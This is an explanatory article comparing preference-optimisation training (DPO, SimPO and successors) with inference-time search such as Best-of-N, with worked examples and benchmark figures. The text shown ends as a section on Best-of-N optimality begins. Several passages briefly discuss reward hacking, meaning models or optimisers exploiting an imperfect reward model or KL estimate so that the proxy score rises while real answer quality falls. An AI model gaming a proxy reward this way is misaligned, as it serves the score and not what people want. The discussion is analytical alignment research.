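# Inference-time search and preference optimisation for instruction following

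## Aligning a model by training and by search

A large language model spends most of its training learning to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in text that comes largely from the internet. This makes it good at continuing documents, but a document that opens with a request does not always continue with an answer. Given the line "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", the model may continue with more requests, as some web pages do. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described this problem and a way to fix it, which OpenAI used to train its InstructGPT models, forerunners of ChatGPT. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on human feedback to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so size alone had not solved the problem.

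Preference optimisation fine-tunes a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that answers people prefer become more likely. Inference-time search leaves the weights unchanged. Each time a user asks something, it generates several candidate answers, or parts of answers, and a separate scoring model chooses among them. The two methods have more in common than these descriptions suggest, and whether search can do as well as training is a practical question for anyone who wants a model to follow instructions better.

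### What following an instruction means

Some instructions contain constraints that anyone can check, such as a limit of two paragraphs, but others leave most of what the user wants unstated. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a helpful model to follow the instruction and also to infer what the user meant when the prompt only hinted at it. They had labellers note whether an answer attempted the right task, met the stated constraints and invented facts. But about 57% of their prompts asked for open-ended generation or brainstorming, and a request for a short story about a bear has no correct answer to compare against. Their main measure was therefore human preference, measured by how often labellers preferred one model's answer to another's. The labellers had not written the prompts, so even this measure depends on a guess about what the user wanted.

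The first step is to train the model to imitate good answers. Contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 training prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. The result is a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model, which has learned from example answers but not yet from preferences. Preference optimisation and inference-time search both start from such a model.

### Turning preferences into a score

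Demonstrations are expensive, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason why the field moved on to comparisons. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats as central the deeper reason that nobody can write down what people want from an answer as a formula to optimise, so preference data is used instead.

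Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better answer in each pair. Ouyang and colleagues collected many pairs by asking a labeller to rank four to nine answers. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36.

A reward model learns from these pairs to give any single answer a score. Its builders usually take the SFT model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. To connect scores with choices they use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

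P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Then exp(2) is 7.39, exp(1) is 2.72, and the predicted probability that the labeller chooses A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeller's choice. The penalty is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the labeller chose A and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if the labeller chose B, in which case training makes a larger adjustment, towards scoring B above A. Repeating this over many thousands of pairs fits the scores to the labellers' choices as closely as the model allows.

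The formula uses only the difference between scores, as Lambert points out, so scores of 12 and 11 would have given the same 0.73. A score therefore has no meaning on its own, and a 3 on one prompt is not evidence of a better answer than a 2 on another.

To test how well reward models predict people's preferences, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the labellers they had learned from. Two labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a 2022 reward model predicted a labeller's choices roughly as well as another labeller did. That is respectable but leaves a lot of room for error. Some of the error comes from reducing preferences to a single number. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a set of slides that accompanies Lambert's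 textbook, lists what such a number leaves out, namely that preferences drift, depend on context and framing, have several dimensions, and can be intransitive (a person may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A). For this reason, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, distinguish the proxy reward, which is the score a reward model computes, from the true reward, which is the quality that people care about and nobody can measure directly.

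### The target that training and search share

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) showed that when a language model is optimised only for a reward model's score, the best policy puts all its probability on the single top-scoring answer. In practice, researchers see repetitive and less fluent text. A perfect reward model would not prevent this, because the objective does not reward variety. Rafailov and colleagues add that a reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, so its scores become unreliable when the language model's answers move far from them.

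The standard remedy charges the model for moving away from its starting point. KL divergence measures the distance. For a new distribution π over answers y to a prompt x, it is

KL(π ‖ p_SFT) = Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / p_SFT(y|x) ),

with the sum running over all possible answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as π favours answers that the SFT model rarely gives. The objective is then to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets how much reward must be on offer to justify a given departure. One distribution maximises it:

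target(y|x) = p_SFT(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over every possible answer, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective can be rewritten as β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and the target. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals the target, so the target maximises the objective. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the SFT model as the prior belief about what to answer and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

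A toy example shows the role of β. The prompt is to give two uses of baking soda in one sentence, and the SFT model can give only three answers.

| Candidate answer | SFT probability | Score r | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two uses, in a long paragraph | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| B: one sentence, only one use | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.052 |
| C: one sentence, two uses | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.946 |
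| Average score | 0.50 | | 1.06 | 1.94 |
| KL divergence from the SFT model | 0 | | 0.30 | 2.02 |

At β = 1 the numerators are 0.6 × 1 = 0.600, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 and 0.1 × 7.389 = 0.739. Dividing each by their sum, Z = 2.154, gives the fourth column. The probability of the best answer, C, rises from a tenth to about a third, but the SFT model's tendency to ramble still affects the distribution. At β = 0.25 the scores count four times as much, and C gets almost all the probability.

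At β = 1, the objective is 1.06 − 0.30 ≈ 0.77 for the target and 0.50 for the untouched SFT model. A model that always gave answer C would have an average score of 2 and a KL divergence of 2.30, so its objective would be −0.30. At β = 0.25, its objective would be 1.42, close to the target's 1.44. As β shrinks towards zero, the target approaches pure reward maximisation, and as β grows, it returns to the SFT model. Papers differ in how they define β. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes the same two extremes, but its β is the inverse of the one used here.

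According to Khalaf and colleagues, almost all current alignment methods aim for this trade-off between reward and divergence. They include DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and Best-of-N, which samples N complete answers and returns the one with the highest score. Some methods fit this idealised target only loosely. For example, SimPO, a later relative of DPO, drops the explicit comparison with the SFT model.

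### One approximation for all prompts, or a new one for each

The target takes a minute to compute when there are only three possible answers. A real model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10^470 different answers of 100 tokens, and Z(x) is a sum over all of them. Generating the answer one token at a time does not avoid the problem because, as Khalaf and colleagues show, choosing even the next token correctly requires a sum over every way the answer could continue. Comparing two particular answers is easy, since Z(x) cancels from the ratio of their probabilities, but drawing an answer from the target is hard, so every practical method approximates.

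Training approximates the target once, by adjusting the weights until the model's distribution is close to the target on average over a large set of training prompts. The trained model then answers each new prompt in a single pass. Search leaves the SFT model unchanged and uses samples from it to build a new approximation for each prompt. Korbak and colleagues match training to variational inference and search to sampling-based inference, two older families of statistical techniques. Their framing also separates errors in the target from errors in approximating it. A poor reward model defines the wrong target and so harms both training and search, but the two methods can differ in how well they approximate a given target.

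Faria and Smith (2025) argue in *Sample, Don't Search* that the difference favours search, because a single set of weights that serves all prompts loses accuracy on individual ones, while search can use more compute on the prompt at hand to be more accurate. But search depends on what the SFT model happens to produce, a limitation that *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) calls fundamental for sampling-based methods. In the toy case, eight draws from the SFT model miss answer C 43% of the time. An answer that the SFT model gives once in a million draws is out of reach for any practical search, but training can in principle make it common.

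### Why use search, and what it costs

Companies keep the weights of many leading models private, so customers who can only send prompts cannot align these models by training. Search needs much less access. The method Faria and Smith propose requires only that the model continue a partial response, so it could run through a commercial interface, although they tested it only on models with open weights.

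Preferences also vary between users and over time, but a fine-tuned model has one set built in. With search, an operator can swap the reward model or adjust β. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) lists methods that imitate a DPO model at several values of β without retraining for each, and others that adapt to one person's preferences during generation. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) attributes the interest in these methods to the high cost of reinforcement learning on large models.

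Search uses extra compute on every query. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) considers the mildest case, two candidates per prompt, which doubles the compute needed for generation. Users need not wait twice as long, since servers can generate the candidates in parallel and share the memory that holds the prompt. The paper also treats the reward model as a small burden, because it scores only once, at the end, and can run alongside providers' existing safety filters. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling* attributes most of the inefficiency to the external reward model. The two papers differ because they consider different methods. Scoring a finished answer once is quick compared with generating it, but scoring fragments repeatedly during generation is not.

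### What it would mean for search to match training

Most published claims rest on a judge model, a language model that grades or compares answers. *Inference Time Alignment with Reward-Guided Tree Search* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) reports that its search method performs comparably to preference-tuned models on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, two benchmarks scored by judge models. Such results are only as reliable as the judge, and the judge and the reward model may both give high scores to answers that people would not prefer.

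Two models match in a stricter sense when people prefer their answers equally. Ouyang and colleagues measured human preference by having labellers compare each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, their 175-billion-parameter SFT model. A user would care most about this kind of match, but measuring it takes time and paid labellers, so judge scores often replace it.

Neither of these senses accounts for compute, so a search could count as matching a trained model even if it needs a thousand candidates to equal one of the model's answers. The third sense is equal quality for equal compute. *HyperAlign* (2026), a paper on image generators, calculates total compute time as training time plus the time per prompt multiplied by the number of prompts. Its method, which trains a small network to replace per-image search, took 8.83 hours for 1,000 prompts, including 8 hours of training. The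 quicker of two search methods took 66 hours. On those figures, the trained method takes less total time than the quicker search after about 120 prompts.

The break-even point for chatbots, where search has used as much compute as training, can be roughly estimated, though image generators are a poor guide to it. Faria and Smith estimate that DPO training for Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, took about 1.75 × 10^19 arithmetic operations for 271,000 preference pairs. At two operations per parameter per token, a 500-token answer from such a model requires about 8 × 10^12. Best-of-N with eight candidates adds seven answers to write and, with a reward model of the same size, eight to score, or about 1.2 × 10^14 operations per prompt. Search would therefore use more compute than training after about 150,000 prompts. A popular product could reach that number within hours, while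 a research group may never reach it. The estimate assumes that a suitable reward model already exists. Search will save far less compute for a team that has to train one on the same pairs first.

Papers differ in which compute they count when comparing training with search, and the result depends on that choice. When Faria and Smith compared search with the DPO version of Tülu 3, they let the DPO model draw many samples per question too, so that both had a similar inference budget. They left the compute used for DPO training out of the plot.

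## How preference optimisation changes the model

The older way to train towards the target distribution uses reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to favour answers that score well. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains towards the same distribution without a reward model.

### From the shared target to the DPO loss

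The usual reading of the target formula starts from a reward and finds the best distribution. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead. Dividing both sides by p_SFT(y|x), taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

r(x,y) = β · log( target(y|x) / p_SFT(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

This works in the baking-soda example. At β = 1, the probability of answer C rose from 0.10 to 0.343. The logarithm of 0.343/0.10 is 1.23, and adding log Z, which is 0.77, gives C's score of 2. For answer B, the sum is 0.23 + 0.77 = 1, which is B's score.

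Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, but the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so the β · log Z(x) term in both cancels. For C and B, the difference is 1.23 − 0.23 = 1, whatever the value of Z(x).

The last step puts the model in training, π_θ (θ stands for its weights), in place of the target. Write y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one. The loss for one pair is

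L_DPO = −log σ( β · log[ π_θ(y_w|x) / p_SFT(y_w|x) ] − β · log[ π_θ(y_l|x) / p_SFT(y_l|x) ] ),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This is the penalty used to train a reward model, except that an answer's score is now β times the logarithm of how much the model has raised its probability above the SFT model's. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can express any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry formula, so in principle nothing is lost by dropping the separate reward model.

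The DPO loss also has no separate KL penalty. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the penalty is now implicit in the comparison with the SFT model, and β still sets its strength. For the model to predict a 73% preference for one response over another, their scores must differ by 1, so their log-ratios must differ by 1/β. That difference is 1 at β = 1 but 10 at β = 0.1, a far larger departure from the SFT model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) tried β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 when tuning the DPO baseline in *SimPO*.

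### The loss for one pair

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Suppose a preferred answer has 100 tokens and a rejected answer has 150. The SFT model gives them log-probabilities of −120 and −150, and β is 0.1.

| State of the model | Log-probability, preferred | Log-probability, rejected | Difference in scores | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −120 | −150 | 0 | 0.693 |
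| After training, case 1 | −110 | −165 | 2.5 | 0.079 |
| After training, case 2 | −125 | −180 | 2.5 | 0.079 |

Before training, the model is identical to the SFT model, so both scores are zero and the loss is ln 2. In case 1, the preferred answer has gained 10 and the rejected answer has lost 15, so the difference in scores is 0.1 × (10 + 15) = 2.5 and the loss falls to −ln σ(2.5) = 0.079. The next update also shrinks, because the weight on the gradient has dropped from 0.5 to σ(−2.5) = 0.076. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

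Case 2 has the same loss, although the preferred answer is now about 150 times less likely than before training. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, and the rejected answer's probability has fallen further. The lost probability goes to other answers, and this pair contains no information about them. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a known problem of DPO and related methods.

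### SimPO and the division by length

SimPO drops the SFT model from the loss and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token:

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ ).

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, and γ is the margin by which the preferred answer's score must exceed the other's. β only scales the scores and no longer controls the distance from the SFT model, so its values are not comparable with DPO's. Meng and colleagues first used β = 2.5 and γ = 1.4 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's 2024 chat model.

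In case 1 above, the preferred answer averages −110/100 = −1.1 per token and the rejected answer −165/150 = −1.1. Their scores are equal, so the SimPO loss is −ln σ(−1.4) = 1.62. DPO would change the model little on this pair, but SimPO would keep training until the preferred answer's tokens were clearly more probable. Meng and colleagues regard the difference as a flaw in DPO, because the SFT model isn't used when the trained model writes an answer. In almost half of the training pairs that a DPO model's own scores ranked correctly, the preferred answer had the lower average log-probability.

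The loss divides by length because every additional token lowers the sum. Before training, the rejected answer in the example has the lower total (−150 against −120) although its tokens are more probable on average. When the preferred answer is longer, a loss based on totals pushes the model to inflate the probability of long text to make up the difference. Meng and colleagues tested this by removing the division on a Mistral-7B model. Its answers on AlpacaEval 2 became about a quarter longer, often with repetitive patterns. Its length-controlled win rate (LC), which estimates how often the judge model would prefer its answers at equal length, fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%. Setting the margin γ to zero reduced the win rate less, to 16.8%. With a very large margin, the model separated preferred from rejected answers more reliably, but its own answers got worse.

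Because SimPO's loss leaves out the SFT model, it doesn't limit how far the weights move. Meng and colleagues relied on a small learning rate and varied training data, and measured a fairly small KL divergence in practice, but they acknowledge that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its answers degenerate. *AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference model, which gives every token the same probability. This is a fair description of what SimPO leaves out, but it doesn't explain the margin, γ, because a uniform model gives both answers the same value once log-probabilities are divided by length, which would make γ zero.

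### Where the preference pairs come from

Much of this research uses UltraFeedback for training, a dataset of about 61,000 triples, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Xiao and colleagues call these human preferences, but the title of the UltraFeedback paper refers to "scaled AI feedback", so a model judged the answers before this training began.

Meng and colleagues used UltraFeedback in two ways. In their "Base" setting, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on example conversations and then trained it on UltraFeedback's preference pairs. In their "Instruct" setting, they started from a finished chat model, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and kept only the dataset's prompts. The chat model wrote five new answers to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, so the model learned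 from answers it might give. Meng and colleagues treat the chat model as the SFT model, but note that its developers did not disclose its full training, which may already have included preference optimisation.

The Instruct procedure is close to Best-of-N with five candidates, but it runs once for about 61,000 training prompts (some 300,000 answers) rather than for every user's question. The DPO loss doesn't use a reward model, but the procedure still uses one to label the answers.

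### How much the labeller matters

Meng and colleagues first used PairRM, a reward model that ranks answers by comparing them in pairs. In July 2024 they relabelled the answers with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model built on Llama 3, and called the result version 0.2. The table gives LC scores on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 26.0 before tuning. IPO and KTO are other methods that train directly on preferences.

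| Method | PairRM labels | ArmoRM labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 33.1 | 34.1 | 1.0 |
| IPO | 35.6 | 46.8 | 11.2 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 48.2 | 7.9 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 53.7 | 9.0 |

With PairRM labels, replacing DPO with SimPO raised the length-controlled (LC) win rate by 4.4 points. Keeping DPO and switching to ArmoRM labels raised it by 7.9. SimPO also improved with ArmoRM labels, but the labels may not account for all of that gain, since Meng and colleagues also changed its settings to β = 10 and γ = 3 for version 0.2. With ArmoRM labels, both methods had a raw win rate of 47.5%, and SimPO's LC advantage came from its shorter answers.

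In a comparison of search with training, "as good as SimPO" could therefore mean 44.7 or 53.7 on the same model and prompts. The choice of reward model can also bias the comparison. ArmoRM gives better guidance than PairRM, so if a search that selects answers with ArmoRM beats a DPO model trained on PairRM's choices, the reward model may be the reason. A fair test would use the same reward model for both search and training.

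### Later methods on the same model

Researchers were still using Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 2026, so the field can be followed on one model. Most newer methods try to avoid tuning β and γ by hand. In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that most settings of β made DPO much worse on a Mistral-7B model, sometimes worse than the starting model.

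Their own method, RMiPO, keeps the SimPO loss but gives each pair its own margin. It measures how much the prompt raises the probability of each answer compared with the answer's probability when there is no prompt. A stock phrase such as "That's a great question" is likely after almost anything, so the prompt raises its probability very little. If the prompt favours the preferred answer no more than the rejected one, the margin is 1.6, and it shrinks towards 0.3 as the preferred answer's advantage grows. The model thus gets a stronger push on the pairs it cannot yet tell apart. Liao and colleagues report these LC scores:

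| Method | What it changes | LC |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (2023) | | 40.3 |
| β-DPO (2024) | adjusts β according to the quality of the pair | 43.4 |
| SimPO (2024) | average log-probability, fixed margin | 44.7 |
| ε-DPO (2025) | adjusts β for each pair by testing slightly higher and lower values | 46.4 |
| α-DPO (2025) | margin for each pair, based on how far the model has moved from the SFT model | 46.6 |
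| SimPER (2025) | compares typical token probabilities directly, with no β or γ | 48.5 |
| RMiPO (2026) | margin for each pair, based on the prompt's influence | 49.1 |

The difference between the top two methods is too small to mean much, since Meng and colleagues give a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for the raw win rates of similar models. The DPO and SimPO scores are identical to those Meng and colleagues published for PairRM labels. If the newer methods also trained on those labels, two years of work on the loss improved on SimPO by 4.4 points, about half the gain from changing the labeller in 2024. None of the scores reaches the 53.7 of SimPO version 0.2.

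Other papers report much higher scores. Wu and colleagues, who developed α-DPO, report an LC score of 58.7 for an 8-billion-parameter model, 12 points above the figure in Liao and colleagues' table. Better labels could account for much of that gap, but so could other differences in set-up. Xiao and colleagues reused the data from SimPO version 0.2 and measured 65.9 for DPO, where Meng and colleagues had measured 48.2. The training data were the same, so the difference of nearly 18 points must come from something else, such as the judge model or the way the models generated their answers. Comparisons within one paper are therefore a much safer way to judge whether search has caught up than comparisons between papers.

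Xiao and colleagues found that truncating both answers in each pair to the length of the shorter one raised DPO's score from 65.9 to 70.4. Truncation puts more weight on the opening, where they argue that mistakes do the most damage. But answers became about a fifth shorter, the raw win rate fell from 63.3% to 58.2%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult technical requests, fell from 36.3% to 29.1%.

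### Side effects

Preference tuning can damage abilities that the preference pairs do not cover. Meng and colleagues tested their models on GSM8K, which contains school-level maths word problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 68.7% before tuning. After tuning on PairRM labels, it solved 49.8% with DPO and 50.7% with SimPO. The scores were only slightly higher with ArmoRM labels, at 54.5% for DPO and 55.7% for SimPO. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose from 51.7% to 60.7% with SimPO.

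Case 2 in the worked example suggests one reason for the loss in maths, and Meng and colleagues consider a similar one. Changing a single token can make a correct solution wrong, so the two answers in a pair may be almost identical. Training that lowers the probability of the wrong answer can then lower that of the right one too. Models that were also trained to imitate the preferred answers kept most of their maths ability. Adding such a term to SimPO restored its GSM8K score to 64.1% but cut its LC score from 53.7 to 41.4.

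The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, involves a similar trade-off. Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO at three learning rates and tested it on maths and knowledge questions. Their prompts had no worked examples, so the scores differ from those above.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 LC | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
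| SimPO, rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, rate 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

The model with the headline LC score of 53.7 lost 21 points in maths and 7 in general knowledge. A gentler training run scored 9 points lower on LC but lost almost nothing elsewhere, and its model would be better for many uses. Search avoids this trade-off because an operator can switch it off for maths questions and get the original model's answers.

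The damage does not occur in every model. When Meng and colleagues repeated the procedure on Gemma-2-9B-it, Google's 9-billion-parameter chat model, with ArmoRM labels, LC rose from 51.1 to 72.4 while GSM8K moved from 87.4% to 88.0% and MMLU from 72.7% to 72.2%. Changing the learning rate made little difference. They suspect that an underlying difference between the two model families explains the results, but do not identify it. They also submitted the tuned Gemma model to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, where it placed 25th in September 2024, compared with 36th for the original. People as well as judge models therefore preferred the tuned version.

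## Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N is the simplest form of search and one of the most widely used. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, trace it to a 2020 paper on summarisation by Stiennon and colleagues. It has three steps:

1. Draw N complete answers to the prompt from the SFT model, each independently of the others.
2. Score each answer with the reward model.
3. Return the answer with the highest score and discard the rest.

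For the baking-soda prompt, Best-of-4 returns A, the rambling answer, only if all four draws are A, which has probability 0.6⁴ = 0.13. It returns C, the best answer, if at least one draw is C, which has probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34. It returns B with the remaining probability of 0.53. The average score rises from 0.50 to 1.21, and the KL divergence from the SFT model is 0.52.

### Win rate and KL divergence

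Raw scores aren't comparable across prompts, so a general formula usually uses an answer's rank instead. This rank, u, is the share of the SFT model's answers to the same prompt that score lower, so an answer with u = 0.9 beats 90% of them. The candidate with the highest score also has the highest u, so Best-of-N still returns the same answer. If answers never tie, the u of an answer sampled from the SFT model is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

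Each answer has a rank between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). The best of N candidates ranks below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N. The probability density of its rank is therefore N·u^(N−1), compared with a constant 1 for a single sampled answer. At N = 4, an answer at the top of the ranking becomes four times as likely as before, one in the middle half as likely, and one at u = 0.1 about 1/250 as likely.

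Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, use this density to calculate how often the chosen answer beats a single ordinary answer from the same SFT model. An answer of rank u beats an ordinary one with probability u, so the win rate is the average of u:

win rate = ∫ u · N·u^(N−1) du = N/(N+1).

This result also follows without calculus. The N candidates and the one opponent are N + 1 draws from the same model, each equally likely to be the best, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(N + 1).

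The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density, because the SFT model's density is 1. That is log N + (N−1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u for the best of N is −1/N. Hence

KL = log N − (N−1)/N.

The table gives the KL divergence in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| N | Win rate, reward model as judge | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate, outside judge that agrees on 70% of pairs |
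|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 67% |
| 8 | 89% | 1.20 | 73% |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 | 78% |
| 64 | 98% | 3.17 | 85% |

The figures in the second column hold only when the reward model itself is the judge, so they don't measure how good the reward model is. Best-of-N would also "win" 80% of the time at N = 4 with a reward model that gave each answer a fixed random score, because it returns the answer with the highest score.

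The last column is a rough calculation for a judge whose preferences differ from the reward model's. It assumes that the two sets of scores are jointly normal and that the judge and the reward model agree on the better of two random answers 70% of the time, which is about the rate at which Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of new labellers. The win rate at N = 4 drops to 67%, and even N = 64 gives only 85%. These figures are probably too high at large N, where real quality can fall as the reward model's score rises. They also depend on the opponent, which here is the SFT model's ordinary answer. A benchmark usually compares answers with those of another, often stronger, model.

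The assumption that answers never tie is reasonable for open-ended requests, where the model has many possible replies and none is very likely. It fails when the SFT model gives nearly the same answer every time, because there is then nothing to choose between among the N candidates. Repeated answers also make the true KL divergence smaller than the formula predicts. In the baking-soda example, the true value is 0.52, while the formula gives 0.64.

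### How Best-of-N relates to the shared target

Like the target distribution, Best-of-N multiplies each answer's SFT probability by an exponential, since N·u^(N−1) = N·exp((N−1)·log u). Sessa and colleagues conclude that Best-of-N solves the usual trade-off between reward and divergence exactly, if the reward is log u and β is 1/(N−1). Four candidates correspond to β = 1/3 and 64 to β = 1/63. (When answers can tie, the reward needs a small correction.)

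*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes Best-of-N as reward maximisation without any penalty. This is accurate for the choice among the candidates, since Best-of-N always selects the one with the highest score. However, having only N candidates limits how far it can maximise the reward.

Because the reward is log u, only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score or adding ten to it changes nothing, whereas reinforcement learning is sensitive to the scale of its rewards. Best-of-N also does more to avoid bad answers than to find excellent ones, because the logarithm is steepest near zero. Moving from u = 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69 to the reward, but moving from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.11. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both properties make this objective harder to exploit than a raw score, but they do not prove it.

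In the baking-soda example, a target based on raw scores with β = 0.80 has the same average score as Best-of-4, 1.21, but returns both the best and the worst answers more often. It gives A 21% of the time, B 37% and C 42%, whereas Best-of-4 gives 13%, 53% and 34%. The raw-score target also stays slightly closer to the SFT model, with a KL divergence of 0.47.

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, note that Best-of-N and the raw-score target agree at the extremes. Both are the SFT model when N = 1, and both converge on the top-scoring answer as N grows without limit. For values of N in between, Faria and Smith show under strong assumptions that Best-of-N approximates the raw-score target, with a β that depends on how widely the scores for that prompt vary and falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of log N. Adding candidates therefore moves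 the answer towards higher raw scores quite slowly.

Best-of-N nearly achieves the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL divergence from the SFT model. Gui and colleagues derived the distribution with the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. Its density is proportional to exp(c·u), where the constant c sets how far it moves from the SFT model. The gap is widest at N = 2, where this distribution wins 67.6% of comparisons and Best-of-N wins 66.7%. At the KL divergence of Best-of-4, the win rates are 80.4% and 80%.

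Gui and colleagues see a practical advantage in Best-of-N because it doesn't require measuring KL divergence. Training methods that penalise KL divergence must estimate it from samples, and an optimiser can exploit errors in the estimate. Gui and colleagues also found that KL divergence can miss changes that people would notice, since answer length varied widely in ways that the estimates did not reflect.

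This result assumes that the score used to pick the answer is the true measure of quality. It therefore shows that Best-of-N uses a perfect reward model efficiently, but not how well it works with an imperfect one.

### Soft Best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson

Best-of-N has only one setting, N, which must be a whole number. Increasing N from one to two already raises the win rate from 50% to 67%. Two variants give finer control.

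Soft Best-of-N draws and scores N candidates as before, but picks candidate i with probability proportional to exp(λ·r_i). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, which is the same as drawing a single answer. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary Best-of-N. Suppose the four candidates for the baking-soda prompt are A, A, B and C. At λ = 1, the weights are 1 for each A, 2.72 for B and 7.39 for C, so it picks C with probability 7.39/12.11 = 0.61.

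Soft Best-of-N approximates the target based on raw scores, with β = 1/λ, and the approximation improves as N grows. With λ fixed at 1 and very many candidates, it would return C 34% of the time, matching the target at β = 1, whereas Best-of-N would almost always return C. More candidates therefore bring Soft Best-of-N closer to the target without pushing it further towards the highest scores. Khalaf and colleagues regard this as useful protection against an unreliable reward model, though an operator has to choose both N and λ.

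Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which has a single setting, μ. For each prompt, it draws a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs Best-of-N with that many candidates. Averaging N·u^(N−1) over these random values of N gives the density

(μu + 1) · exp(μ(u − 1)).

The exponential dominates, so the density is close to the ideal exp(c·u). Khalaf and colleagues calculate that, for the same average reward, its KL divergence exceeds that of the ideal by at most 0.007 nats for any μ.

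At μ = 3, or four candidates on average, the Best-of-Poisson formulas give a win rate of 77% and a KL divergence of 0.49. About 5% of prompts get a single candidate, so the user sees an unfiltered answer. Ordinary Best-of-N is already within a percentage point of the ideal win rate, so Best-of-Poisson only slightly improves the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. Its main benefit is that μ can vary continuously. The ideal uses ranks as rewards, so Best-of-Poisson approximates the target for ranks, while Soft Best-of-N with raw scores approximates the target for those scores.

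### Whether Best-of-N is optimal

When the reward model is imperfect, the answer depends on how success is measured. Two papers co-written by Adam Block reach different conclusions.

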